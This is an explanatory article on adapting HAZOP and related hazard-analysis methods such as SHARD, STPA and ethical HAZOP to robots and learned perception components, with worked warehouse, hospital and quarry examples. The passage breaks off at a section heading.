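The condition rightly covers sitting down as well as standing up. Otherwise, the robot could use its last charge to raise a patient and then be unable to help them down. The analyst rated severity for the worst case, so the rating is no lower even though the patient would probably land on the seat.

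The second rating seems too generous. A patient who expects help and doesn't get it may try to stand up alone, and could fall even if the robot never moves. The analyst could have recommended that the robot explain why it won't start and call a staff member.

The project's recommendations also include a display of the mean battery time left. The mean would overstate the time left for a patient who needs more support than usual. If staff will rely on the display, it should show the lower bound as well.

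### Three projects, one analyst each

Guiochet reports results from three projects, MIRAS, PHRIENDS and SAPHARI. The last two involved mobile robots with arms that work among people in factories. In each project, the laboratory recruited one analyst and trained them in the method. The analyst drew the diagrams and checked them with robotics experts and people who knew the setting, including hospital doctors for MIRAS. The analyst then went through the deviations alone, and a trained colleague from the laboratory reviewed the work. Finally, the experts discussed and approved the hazards and recommendations.

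These are the combined figures for use cases and sequence diagrams:

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations analysed | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Judged meaningful | 768 (45%) | 297 (30%) | 152 (6%) |
| Led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards found | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month. If half a person-month is about 80 working hours, the SAPHARI analyst spent less than two minutes on each deviation on average, so most must have been quick to dismiss. The method takes less labor than a conventional HAZOP, in which at least four people attend every session. Guiochet argues that one analyst is enough because the diagrams already contain what the experts know. Where the analyst still has to guess, they write down the assumption for the experts to confirm.

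The drawback of that saving is that the experts discuss a finished list, which makes it easier to correct an entry than to notice one that is missing. In a team, a nurse can object as soon as someone misjudges what a patient would do.

The share of deviations judged meaningful also varied widely, with 45% in PHRIENDS and only 6% in SAPHARI, although the robots were of a similar type. Some of the difference may come from the diagrams, but Guiochet acknowledges that analysts can interpret the same guide word differently. The SAPHARI analyst still found the most hazards, so the number of meaningful deviations is a poor measure of how much a study has found.

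### What the experts' workshop missed

For MIRAS, a safety analyst and robotics experts also held a workshop to carry out a preliminary hazard analysis, an early review of what could go wrong with a system. According to the published comparison, the workshop found eight of the 16 hazards. HAZOP-UML found all 16. These are the eight that the workshop missed, with the number of times each kind of diagram led to them:

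| Hazard | Use cases | Sequence diagrams | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient falls because of an imbalance that the robot didn't cause | 29 | 27 | 30 |
| Patient falls and the alarm is late or missing | 11 | 13 | 32 |
| Patient has a physiological problem and the alarm is late or missing | 15 | 10 | – |
| Robot fails to switch to safe mode when it detects a problem, and keeps moving | 8 | – | – |
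| Robot collides with someone other than the patient | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Robot disturbs medical staff during an intervention | 1 | – | – |
| Robot moves suddenly and injures a patient riding on its seat | – | 3 | – |
| Robot often gives false alarms | – | 3 | – |

The eight hazards the workshop identified all concern the robot and the patient directly, such as collisions, fatigue and clothes caught in moving parts. Of the eight it missed, four involve an alarm or the safe mode, and two involve other people. Experts who picture the robot helping a patient could easily overlook both groups, because alarms and safe modes matter only when something else has gone wrong, and staff appear only now and then.

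The safe-mode hazard is the closest to a failed emergency stop. The published comparison lists it as found through use cases alone, but the hazard list in the same paper traces it to two lines of a sequence diagram, so it is unclear which diagram led the analyst to it. Both list it as a HAZOP-UML finding.

Surprisingly, analyzing the state machine didn't identify this hazard, even though switching to safe mode is a change of state. A simplified version of the MIRAS diagram has an alarm state but no safe mode. If the full version also lacked one, the analyst had no switch to safe mode to apply the guide words to.

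Analysis of the state machine revealed no hazards beyond those already found from the use cases. However, 161 of its 215 deviations led to a recommendation, a much higher share than for the other diagrams. Guiochet considers the state machine worth using because these recommendations differ from the others.

The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the guide words were why HAZOP-UML found more hazards. Guiochet credits much of the result to the diagrams, which covered every scenario of use. A second workshop with the same diagrams and no guide words might have found some of the hazards the first one missed. Guiochet also doesn't say whether the HAZOP-UML analyst had seen the workshop's list, which would have made it easier to find everything on it.

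The developers of HAZOP-UML also trained the analysts and reviewed their work. Guiochet says robot manufacturers now use the method, but reports no trial by an independent team. Such a trial would show whether an analyst who learned the method from the paper could do as well.

The number of hazards an analysis lists depends on judgement. The MIRAS analyst listed falls that the robot causes separately from falls that it doesn't, because they need different remedies, but could have counted them as one hazard. Guiochet regards choosing the right level of description as the method's main difficulty and says it takes a lot of expertise.

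Later work has used parts of the method. LAAS made it the first step in designing safety monitors, which are independent of a robot's main controls. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) proposes applying the five guide words of SHARD to each node of a UML diagram. This would be quicker but would omit prompts such as "part of" and "reverse".

### Things the robot meets along the way

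HAZOP-UML has no place to record the surroundings. A task has the same diagram in bright or dim light, although a patient or a camera may miss a step in the dark. Guiochet calls this an open issue.

A group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory had a similar problem with a robot waiter. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions in 2011 in which the group applied SHARD guide words to the robot's tasks, such as picking up a drink from the bar. The guide words worked well for faults inside the robot. For example, if the door of the drinks compartment doesn't open, the arm may smash into it, spilling the drink and leaving sharp pieces on the floor.

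But the team kept discussing what the robot might run into. If it crosses a room too fast, it may knock over a chair or injure a child, and none of the guide words prompted the team to ask which. Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that the robot has two kinds of task. Mission tasks, such as fetching a drink, are the ones people build it for. Non-mission tasks are everything else it must handle to stay safe, such as avoiding a dog or a wet floor. They thought non-mission tasks might be most of an autonomous robot's work.

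Their method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, therefore starts with the surroundings. Its guide words are categories of things the robot could meet. The examples here come from a later study of a robot that guides residents around a care home:

| Class | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the environment | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Polished tiles, a full-height mirror, lighting of a single colour |
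| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces, volumes | A trailing cable, spilled beads, a wheelchair |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | A cleaning robot, a guide dog, a child playing with the robot |

The obstacles are grouped by shape because no list could cover every possible object, but anything the robot can sense has some shape. For each item, the team describes how the robot should deal with it, then asks how that could fail. In a session on a rescue robot, the team considered a burning room that the robot has to approach. "Too little interaction" meant that the robot doesn't get close enough, and "too much" meant that it drives into the fire.

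Dogramadzi and colleagues tried the method on three robots:

- **The waiter:** a group of four worked on it for less than two hours at a workshop in September 2011. They found that the robot could slip on spilled liquid or broken glass, or fall at a doorstep and hit someone.
- **The rescue robot:** at the same workshop, participants considered a robot that drives over the edge of a drop and injures people below. Their remedies ranged from sensors mounted high on the robot to hooks that catch the edge.
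- **The care-home guide:** a master's student analysed it in 2012. In one entry, the robot doesn't notice a staircase, falls down it and hits the person it is guiding. The remedies include a sensor that points at the floor and a baby gate at the stairs.

These are sensible hazards that a list of the robot's tasks could easily leave out. But the trials were small and incomplete. Workshop participants needed the developers' help to fill in the form, and one session became "a little chaotic". The student brainstormed the care-home list without surveying a real care home. Nobody in the research group knew enough about search and rescue to be confident in the results for the rescue robot. The group also didn't compare the method with an ordinary HAZOP of the same robots, so the trials don't show how many more hazards it finds.

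As with any guide word, someone still has to think of the actual hazard, such as a puddle in the "surface obstacle" category. Visiting the building would probably help more with this than using finer categories.

Dogramadzi and colleagues also criticised the earlier published analysis of MIRAS for considering only its normal operation. The later list of 16 hazards partly addresses this by including collisions with other people and disturbance to medical staff. An analyst could go further by combining the two methods. For the condition that the patient holds both handles, for example, they could ask what happens when the walker reaches a doorstep or a dog runs in front of it.

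The Bristol group hoped that future versions of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, would call for a survey of this kind. They also planned a complete analysis of one robot to test whether the categories cover the foreseeable hazards. They expected a manual survey to become too expensive for robots that do many tasks in many places. Such a robot would have to recognise unfamiliar features while working and develop its own ways of handling them safely.

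### When the user expects something else

EHAZOP, or ethical HAZOP, was first described in 2024. It looks for harm that can arise when a robot follows its design exactly but still surprises the person using it. *Stories and Computing*, a project page from EHAZOP's developers, defines ethical hazards as events or properties of a system that could lead to ethical harm. Examples include deception and loss of privacy.

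A conventional HAZOP compares the system with its design intent, whereas EHAZOP compares it with what the user expects. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) list eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply them to what the robot does, what it looks like and how much it decides for itself. For example, they might ask what would happen if the robot acted with less autonomy than the user expects.

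The developers held two workshops with humanoid robots. Five university researchers took part in the first, and 13 school students aged 13 to 17 in the second. Both groups considered a robot that reminds people to take their medication, offers a video call with a relative when they seem lonely, and suggests stretching exercises when they haven't moved for a while. The hazards included:

| Function | Ethical hazard |
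|---|---|
| All three | The user believes the robot is monitoring them when it isn't |
| All three | The user never agreed to the monitoring, or has forgotten agreeing to it |
| Medication reminder | The user starts to trust the robot with wider medical matters |
| Exercise coach | The user loses the ability to recognise when their own body needs exercise |
| Exercise coach | The user begins to prefer the robot to other people |

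The first of these can also be a safety problem. Someone who falls at home may lie waiting for help because they think the robot has seen them. If the designers never intended the robot to detect falls, it has not departed from its design intent, so a conventional HAZOP could easily miss the danger.

*Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) reports that the first workshop also found two hazards missing from typical lists, such as the one in the British standard BS 8611. The user may lose confidence, or an activity may take on different associations for the user because of how the robot responds to it. The group found both hazards even though it ran out of time to use every guide word.

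Participants thought they would have missed some hazards without EHAZOP, but no group tried the same task without it. Participants also found the open discussion after the guide words more useful than the guide words, so a good discussion leader might have helped them find many of the same hazards without a list. Menon and Rainer call the workshops a proof of concept, with full validation still to come, and say the results support no statistically significant conclusions.

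Who takes part matters more here than in a conventional HAZOP because there is no written specification of what users expect. Menon and colleagues argue that people whom technology has often disadvantaged should take part, since assistive robots are likely to serve them. Yet the workshop participants were researchers and teenagers, whose expectations of a medication reminder may be quite different from those of a frail 85-year-old.

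The developers have added a companion method called CHAZOP, or creative HAZOP, to make such workshops accessible to people without technical training. Participants use guide words such as "too much" and "never" to improve a written description of the robot, for example by asking whether an important fact comes too late for the reader. EHAZOP participants then work from that description. Writers who tested CHAZOP in Belfast found it helpful, but they used it on their own fiction. Describing a real robot would be a harder test, because the description has to be accurate as well as readable.

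## Why is software difficult for the method, and what helps?

A HAZOP team studying a pump knows roughly how it can fail, because pumps leak, clog and wear out in much the same ways everywhere. Software doesn't wear out, and when a robot's program causes an accident, it has often run exactly as written, with the mistake there from the start. The guide words still apply, but the team has to look for the causes in different places.

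### Mistakes that never wear out

Suppose the programmers of the warehouse robot make it ignore any object less than 30 centimetres high, so that it doesn't stop for scraps of packaging. The robot will then always ignore a worker who is lying on the floor. A team that applies "no" to "detect a person" may think of a broken scanner and miss this rule, because nothing has broken. Pumfrey (1999) points out in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* that a cause inside the software is always a fault in its design or code.

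Some of the usual protections are much weaker against software faults. A spare brake helps because two brakes seldom fail at once, but a spare computer running the same program has the same fault. Even frequent testing will miss a fault that appears only when someone is lying in front of the robot, unless the tests include that situation. If a company runs the program on 50 robots, all 50 have the fault. The team will usually learn more by asking which rules in the program could produce the deviation, and in what circumstances, than by estimating a failure rate.

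### When every part works

The robot sometimes carries long pipes that stick out on both sides. Its scanner would report them as obstacles, so a filter deletes all readings within 20 centimetres of the load. The braking software stops the robot for any person who appears in the remaining data. Both programs do what their designers intended, but the robot won't stop for someone standing 10 centimetres from the pipes.

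A team that studies the filter and the braking software as separate parts will find no deviation in either. It is more likely to find the problem if it also applies the guide word "no" to the whole function, "stop for a person", and follows the data from the scanner to the brakes.

### The right message at the wrong moment

A message with the right content can still be dangerous if it arrives at the wrong time. Suppose an operator sends the robot "go", notices someone in the aisle, and sends "stop" a moment later. If the network delivers the two messages in the opposite order, the robot stops and then drives off. The guide words "before" and "after" are much more useful for finding this problem than "more" and "less". A simple remedy is to number the commands so that the robot can discard any command older than the last one it obeyed.

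### Shared computers and overnight updates

As with the emergency stop, one crash can disable several functions that share a computer, but a HAZOP worksheet may not show this. A team might list the speed limit as a safeguard against "no person detection", and person detection as a safeguard against "no speed limit", even if one crash would disable both. An extra column listing the computer, power supply and network that each function and safeguard uses would show whether they share equipment.

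Pumfrey developed a separate method, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis, for software that shares hardware. He tried it on an aircraft's cockpit display, where the most critical programs ran on the same processors as less critical ones. The analysts assumed the less critical programs would always behave in the worst conceivable way, and looked for evidence that the most critical ones would still be protected.

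This assumption also helps with updates. If the robot's brakes protect people no matter what the route-planning software does, engineers can change that software without repeating the analysis of the brakes. They do have to show that the new software can't interfere with the braking, for example by using up the processor's time.

Without such a separation, an update can make much of the worksheet outdated. Pumfrey warns that an analysis loses much of its value if the finished software differs from the design the analysts studied. He also tells analysts to study the design exactly as it stands, without mentally correcting even obvious mistakes, because otherwise the worksheet won't match any real version. A company can update the software on a whole fleet of robots overnight, while most changes to a plant require pipefitters. The 2019 accident with the guided vehicle and the tile pallets followed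 a software change. If each row of the worksheet names the programs it depends on, the team can at least find the rows it needs to review after an update.

### Adapting HAZOP to computers

From 1988, ICI, where HAZOP began, used a computer version of the method on every new programmable controller it installed. According to Pumfrey, this version was really a checklist based on the company's records of past incidents. In the early 1990s, several engineers proposed guide words for computers instead. One proposal used "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" for signals but left out timing.

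The UK Ministry of Defence then drafted a safety standard that named HAZOP as a method it could require on defence projects. There was little guidance on applying HAZOP to computers, so the ministry commissioned Defence Standard 00-58, *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996). "Programmable electronics" covers anything that runs software. The second edition (2000) remained current until December 2004.

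The standard keeps HAZOP's basic procedure but has separate chapters on how to represent the design, which properties to examine and how to use the guide words. The main change is in what the team follows through the system. In a computer-based system, this can be information instead of material, according to China's HAZOP guide, *AQ/T 3049—2013* (2013). The team then has to agree on what each guide word means. "More" information, for instance, could be a larger number, a message that arrives too often, or one that goes to too many receivers.

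### Five words for one message

Pumfrey developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) at about the same time as the defence standard. He treats each message as a service that delivers a certain value at a certain time. A message can therefore fail to arrive (omission), arrive when none was expected (commission), arrive too early or too late (early and late), or contain the wrong information (value).

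The first version of SHARD had separate guide words for each combination of data type and communication method, such as "stuck at 0" for a yes-or-no signal. In trials, this constrained the analysts too much, so Pumfrey went back to the five general words.

Analysts start with the system's outputs, such as the braking force, and work back towards the sensors. By the time they reach the scanner, they already know what happens if the robot brakes too late, so they only have to ask whether the scanner could cause this. Before applying any guide words to a message, they also ask whether its intended behaviour is safe. Pumfrey tells them to compare that behaviour with the system's purpose rather than the specification, which may itself be wrong. This check gives them a chance to notice the 30-centimetre rule.

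Take the message that tells the warehouse robot's brake controller how far away the nearest obstacle is. The design intent could be:

- Ten times a second, the scanner sends the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, in metres.
- The controller starts to brake when this distance falls below 1.5 metres.

As in the emergency-stop example, the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.75 metres to stop once it is braking. Waiting for the next message can take 0.1 seconds, and sending it and engaging the brakes takes another 0.1 seconds. The robot covers up to 0.3 metres during these two delays, so in normal operation it stops at least 0.45 metres short of the obstacle.

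| Guide word | Deviation | What could happen | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The messages stop | The controller keeps using the last distance, 3 metres, and the robot doesn't brake | Brake if no message has arrived for 0.3 seconds |
| Commission | The scanner sends a test reading of 10 metres while the robot is moving | The test reading replaces the real distance | Mark test readings, and reject them unless the robot is parked |
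| Early | The scanner sends the distance before it has finished its sweep | The message leaves out an obstacle on the side not yet scanned | Send the distance only after a complete sweep |
| Late | Each message spends half a second in a queue | The obstacle is 0.75 metres closer than the message indicates | Put the time of measurement in the message, and brake if it is too old |
| Value | After an update, the scanner sends the distance in feet | An obstacle 1.2 metres away appears to be 3.9 metres away | Compare the readings with an object at a known distance after every update |

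Analysts need to specify how many messages are missing and in what pattern. Pumfrey separates a single omission from repeated ones and from a regular gap, such as every third message. If the controller simply waits for the next message, each consecutive missed message adds 0.15 metres to the stopping distance. After two missed messages, the robot still stops 0.15 metres short of the obstacle. After three, it stops just as it touches the obstacle, and after four, it hits the obstacle at about 0.7 metres per second.

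The omission in the table also shows how one deviation can turn into another. When the message is missing, the controller still has the old distance in memory and keeps using it in correct calculations, so the omission becomes a wrong value. Pumfrey considers this kind of change important in tracing causes and effects.

"Late" needs a separate remedy. Queued messages still arrive ten times a second, so the controller never brakes for going 0.3 seconds without one. It can tell that the distances are old only from the time they were measured.

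SHARD can be slow at first. In one trial, a team of five took two days to analyse seven flows of information in an aircraft system, partly because only two of them fully understood the diagrams. The team did confirm a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described. Smaller, less formal groups made better progress, and SHARD doesn't require a full team at every stage. In another trial, an aircraft manufacturer's analyst found a problem that the developers had discovered only when they tested the equipment. The analysis cost less than 1/25 as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey says that one find distorts such figures, and regards SHARD's cost as broadly similar to that of other methods.

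### STPA in four steps

Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for inadequate control, whether or not anything has failed or departed from its intent. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, developed the method, and its handbook is free. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, describe four steps, shown here for a fleet of warehouse robots:

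1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury to a worker. The hazard is a robot moving in an aisle where someone is clearing up fallen crates.
2. **Draw who controls what.** The fleet software sends each robot "pause" and "resume". In return, it receives the robots' positions and a count of the people who pass through a gate at the end of the aisle.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** "Resume" is unsafe if the fleet software sends it while someone is still in the aisle.
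4. **Work out how this could happen.** Two workers walk in side by side and the gate counts them as one. When one of them leaves, the count falls to zero and the fleet software sends "resume".

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which any command can be unsafe:

| Problem with the command | Robot example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A robot that has paused in front of a fire exit never gets "resume" |
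| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | A robot gets "resume" while a worker is in the aisle |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A robot gets "resume" before a worker has strapped down its load |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A robot on a ramp releases its brakes before it has come to rest |

A HAZOP team could find the same danger by applying "early" to "resume". But the STPA team has already drawn the gate and its count in the second step, so it is more likely to ask how the fleet software determines that the aisle is empty.

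### MammoBot: two methods on one robot

MammoBot is a prototype robot with two arms that supports patients with a weak upper body during a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patient because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* describes how the robot's developers worked with clinical, robotics and legal experts to analyse it using both SHARD and STPA.

They first drew the whole examination as a diagram with eight actions, such as positioning the arms, and ten decisions, such as whether the patient is all right. They then applied SHARD's words to each of these 18 steps, leaving out words that made no sense for a step. This gave 77 deviations, of which they rated 33 as high hazards:

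| Guide word | Deviations | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18 | 7 |
| Commission | 18 | 8 |
| Early | 12 | 7 |
| Late | 14 | 2 |
| Value | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 77 | 33 |

If the arms move before the patient is ready, they can hurt her, but if they move late, she mostly just has to wait. The developers rated ten of the 14 "late" deviations as no more than an annoyance. The two dangerous ones, noticing a fault too late and responding too late to a request to stop, both affect functions that interrupt a movement.

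The request to stop has three high ratings. The robot may not recognise the spoken word "stop", may process it too slowly, or may stop only some of its motors. The developers recommend several ways to stop the robot, including at least one that doesn't depend on the control screen. MammoBot also has a separate hardware emergency stop.

They used STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient. They found 35 unsafe actions, 19 of them high hazards, and seven general kinds of error, such as misreading an indicator or trusting the automation too much. For example, the radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient is steady, or the patient might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position.

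The developers then revised their requirements for the robot:

| | From SHARD alone | From STPA alone | From both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements refined | 10 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

None of the original 19 requirements stayed the same. For example, the robot originally had to help the patient hold a posture to within 5 millimetres, but now it may do so only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time. A new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

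The study concludes that many of the hazards come from poor timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than component failures. The SHARD table supports this only in part. "Early" and "late" together account for nine of the 33 high hazards, but so does "value", whose typical causes are calibration errors and mixed-up units. Some of the "commission" hazards are also premature actions. The STPA results fit the conclusion better, but the developers had left technical faults out of that analysis, so it could hardly have identified them. Because of this omission, the counts also can't show which method is better at finding hazards.

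Some of the revised requirements may also conflict with the analysis. One requires the robot to relax its arms automatically if it detects discomfort, and another requires it to move into a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" after a fault or interruption. But the SHARD worksheet rates releasing a patient who still relies on the robot's support as a high hazard, because she could lose her balance. The designers would need to make sure the relaxed arms can still hold her up. A team should therefore apply the guide words to its new requirements too.

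All of this comes from a diagram and expert opinion, not from a robot in use at a hospital. The developers see the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as proof of safety.

### The same container carriers, analysed twice

Heikkilä and colleagues, from the Finnish research centre VTT, compared HAZOP and STPA more directly by applying both to a planned fleet of driverless carriers that would move containers around a port. The carriers would share the roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians.

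Two researchers did the HAZOP and three others did the STPA. The analyses took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. Both worked well for delayed commands and commands in the wrong order, probably because STPA's four categories are close to the usual guide words. The HAZOP team was free to add guide words for the special problems of autonomy, but didn't come up with any.

The researchers did notice differences in how the methods work:

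| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A system that is dangerous even though it works as designed | Easy to miss | Part of the search |
| Whether a command had its intended effect | Teams may overlook it | Part of the control diagram |
| Surroundings, such as bad weather | Little emphasis | Every scenario includes them |
| Minor problems | The team records them too | The team concentrates on the worst cases |
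| Learning the method | Mainly a job for the leader | Everyone has to learn its ideas and terms |
| Written results | Depend on who writes them | Fixed wording that is easy to trace, but long and hard to skim |

This was not a strict test. The teams agreed on the description of the system and shared some ideas at the start, which could have made their results more alike. The researchers judged the methods from their own experience and published neither the two lists of hazards nor a count, so nobody else can check what "mostly similar" means. The HAZOP team was half the minimum size BSI recommends. If "similar time" means similar hours per person, the STPA took about one and a half times as much labour as the HAZOP.

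A fair comparison of the two methods is hard to arrange. Pumfrey explains that if the same people use both, they bring ideas from the first analysis into the second. If different people use them, nobody can tell whether the method or the team's skill made the difference. Several teams for each method would help, but safety analysts are expensive.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the STPA handbook's claim that, in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and many other scenarios, with less effort. Heikkilä and colleagues note that the handbook gives no direct references for this. They think STPA might be able to replace HAZOP entirely, but that there isn't yet enough research to say.

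The case for STPA is strongest when the danger lies in how several controllers affect each other. Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues (2023), in *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task*, used STPA to analyse two robots that carry dangerous chemicals around a laboratory. They argue that HAZOP and similar methods are no longer adequate for indirect interactions because they treat a system as a set of almost independent parts. But STPA doesn't estimate how often the robots would collide, so they had to add a simulation, as they would have with HAZOP.

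HAZOP's great advantage is that people can learn it quickly. In Pumfrey's experience of teaching safety methods, it is the easiest. A warehouse worker can understand "what if it comes late?" at once and join in, whereas an STPA session starts with control diagrams and new vocabulary. HAZOP also has standards and well-established software. A team can reduce its main weakness by also asking, as SHARD does, whether the intended behaviour is safe.

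For a robot project with limited time, it seems sensible to use HAZOP or SHARD for most functions and messages, and to keep STPA for the few commands whose safety depends on the situation, such as "resume", "release the load" or "enter the aisle".

### Hazards between machines

Machines in a fleet also send each other messages. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, studied an electric quarry where driverless haulers carry rock from one crusher to another. An excavator feeds the first crusher, and either a conveyor belt or a wheel loader fills the haulers. A central system gives each hauler a route and a task, which the paper calls a mission.

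They adapted the guide words to messages. "More", for example, can mean that a message goes to too many machines or arrives twice, and "reverse" that the sender and receiver have changed places. These are some of the results:

| Guide word | Deviation | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The loader's position arrives late | A hauler comes too close to another machine |
| Part of | A hauler receives only part of its mission | It drives into an area where people are working |
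| Other than | A mission goes to the wrong hauler | It drives into such an area and injures someone |

An ordinary HAZOP of one hauler could miss the last of these, because the hauler carries out its mission perfectly. Only someone who knows what all the haulers should be doing would see the mistake.

The analysts then built fault trees for three outcomes: injury, machine damage and mission failure. The trees combine failures from separate rows of the worksheet, such as those of a hauler's camera, its brakes and the central system's messages. Ul Muram and colleagues single out communication failure as the most vulnerable point, but this is a judgement, as they give no failure rates.

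Some of the paper's remedies don't fit the causes. A mission can go to the wrong hauler because a person gives the wrong command, but the worksheet recommends an efficient networking protocol, which would not correct the command. It would be more useful for each hauler to check a new mission against its own position, its load and a map of the closed areas, and to reject a mission that doesn't fit.

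Most of the causes in the worksheet are also failures or mistakes, such as a lost satellite signal or a wrong command. Machines can all work correctly and still endanger people if their designers understood the same message differently. When one hauler is full, the crusher has to pause until the next is under the conveyor belt. Suppose a hauler reports "arrived" when it is within 2 metres of the loading point, but the crusher's designers took "arrived" to mean directly under the belt. The crusher then restarts too soon, and rock falls beside the hauler, where someone might be standing.

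The "arrived" message has the right content and reaches the right machine at the right time, so the team could apply every guide word to it and find nothing wrong. Ul Muram and colleagues mention wrongly interpreted messages as a danger, but none of their guide words names it directly. A team could add "misunderstood" to its list. Before the study begins, it could also ask the designers of each machine to write down separately what each message means, and then compare their answers.

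## Can guide words find the failures of learned components?

The rule that made the warehouse robot ignore anything under 30 centimetres high was dangerous, but an engineer could find it by reading the program. Suppose the robot instead recognises people with a neural network trained on thousands of labelled camera images. If few of those images showed anyone lying down, the network may also ignore a worker on the floor, and an engineer could not find this fault by reading the code. The team can still describe the failure with the guide word "no", but working out when it will happen is much harder.

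### The missing specification

A HAZOP team recognises a deviation by comparing what a part does with what it should do. For a trained detector, the team can write the intended function as "report every person in the robot's path", but nobody can write a rule that decides for every possible image whether it shows a person. So the team can name the detector's wrong outputs, but it can't work out from the design which images will cause them.

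Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They cite evidence that rules can only partly define categories like "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. This is why engineers train a detector instead of programming it. But a training set can't replace a specification, because a specification applies to every input and a training set is a finite sample. The sample may not represent what the robot will meet, and it often contains few dangerous cases because they are rare.

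Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the checks recommended in ISO 26262 engineers could still use, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones:

| | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't understand the component | 26% | 97% |

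They give no figure for a component with neither, which is the usual situation for a neural network that recognises people.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki were more optimistic about failure analysis in an earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). They argued that any fault inside a trained model results in an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most ordinary software fails, so the existing methods for analysing failures still apply. This is right for the consequences, since a robot that fails to detect a person drives on regardless of why it failed, but it is much less convincing for the causes. They also note that retraining a network on slightly different data can change its internal structure arbitrarily, so a cause that engineers find in one version may not exist in the next.

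Engineers can at least write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, the software can reject any taller "person". This removes some false detections but doesn't help when the network misses a person. For the warehouse robot, a more useful rule might be that people don't vanish. If the network detects someone 3 metres ahead and detects nobody in the next image, the robot should assume the person is still there.

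### Four guide words on one detector

Suppose the robot's camera takes ten images a second, and the network draws a box around each person and estimates their distance.

| Guide word | Wrong output | What the robot does | What the team can't tell from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No box around a person | Drives on | Which people the network misses |
| Late | The first box appears when the person is already close | Brakes without enough room | How large and clear a person must be in the image |
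| Other than | The network labels a person as a crate | Passes too close | Which clothes and postures it confuses with crates |
| Part of | The box covers only the head and shoulders | Misjudges how much room the person needs | Which objects in front of a person cut the box short |

The third column is as reliable as it is for any other part of the robot. The team has to guess what goes in the last column, and a network may fail on images that a human finds easy.

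"Late" also covers two different problems. The computer may take too long to process an image, which engineers can measure and limit as in other software. Or it may process every image on time but not recognise the person until the fourth or fortieth image. That delay depends on the scene, and engineers can't detect it from time stamps.

An average error rate doesn't fill the gap either, because it doesn't show whether the misses occur in a row. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs about 1 metre to stop, so after a person comes within 5 metres it takes about 26 images before it must start braking. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 26 would be practically zero. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses a crouching worker in a dark coat once will probably keep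 missing them. A 1% error rate could therefore mean that the network occasionally misses each worker for a single image, or that it misses one worker in a hundred in every image and the robot hits them.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

Suppose the network finds 99% of people in a standard test, as its developers required, but then misses a worker in the cold store in a thick hooded coat. The function has departed from its intent, "report every person", so the event belongs in a HAZOP. However, ISO 26262 does not cover it, because every component works as built and the standard covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

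ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO published a preliminary version in January 2019 and the full standard in 2022. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, explains that a vehicle can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be hazardous because it doesn't perceive its surroundings well enough. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

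According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the standard adds its own hazard analysis to the one in ISO 26262. Analysts look for harm from inadequate performance, poor awareness of the situation, misuse and badly designed controls. If the risk is too high, they look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the dangerous behaviour. Here the condition is a hooded coat in the cold store. Designers then change the function, for example by lowering the robot's speed there or adding a thermal camera, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

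The standard sorts situations into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A worker walks upright through a well-lit aisle, and tests show that the robot stops | Tests show that the robot misses people in hooded coats |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested the robot with a worker on crutches, but it would stop | The robot would miss a worker carrying a large mirror, but nobody has thought of it |

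*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) presents the explicit treatment of unknown unsafe situations as the standard's main novelty. Designers can't list these situations, but they can reduce their number by searching for them. A HAZOP of the detector's outputs helps little with this search, because "no person detected" is the same deviation whether the cause is a coat or a mirror. Designers need to apply the guide words to the things that can cause the deviation.

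### From guide words to test images

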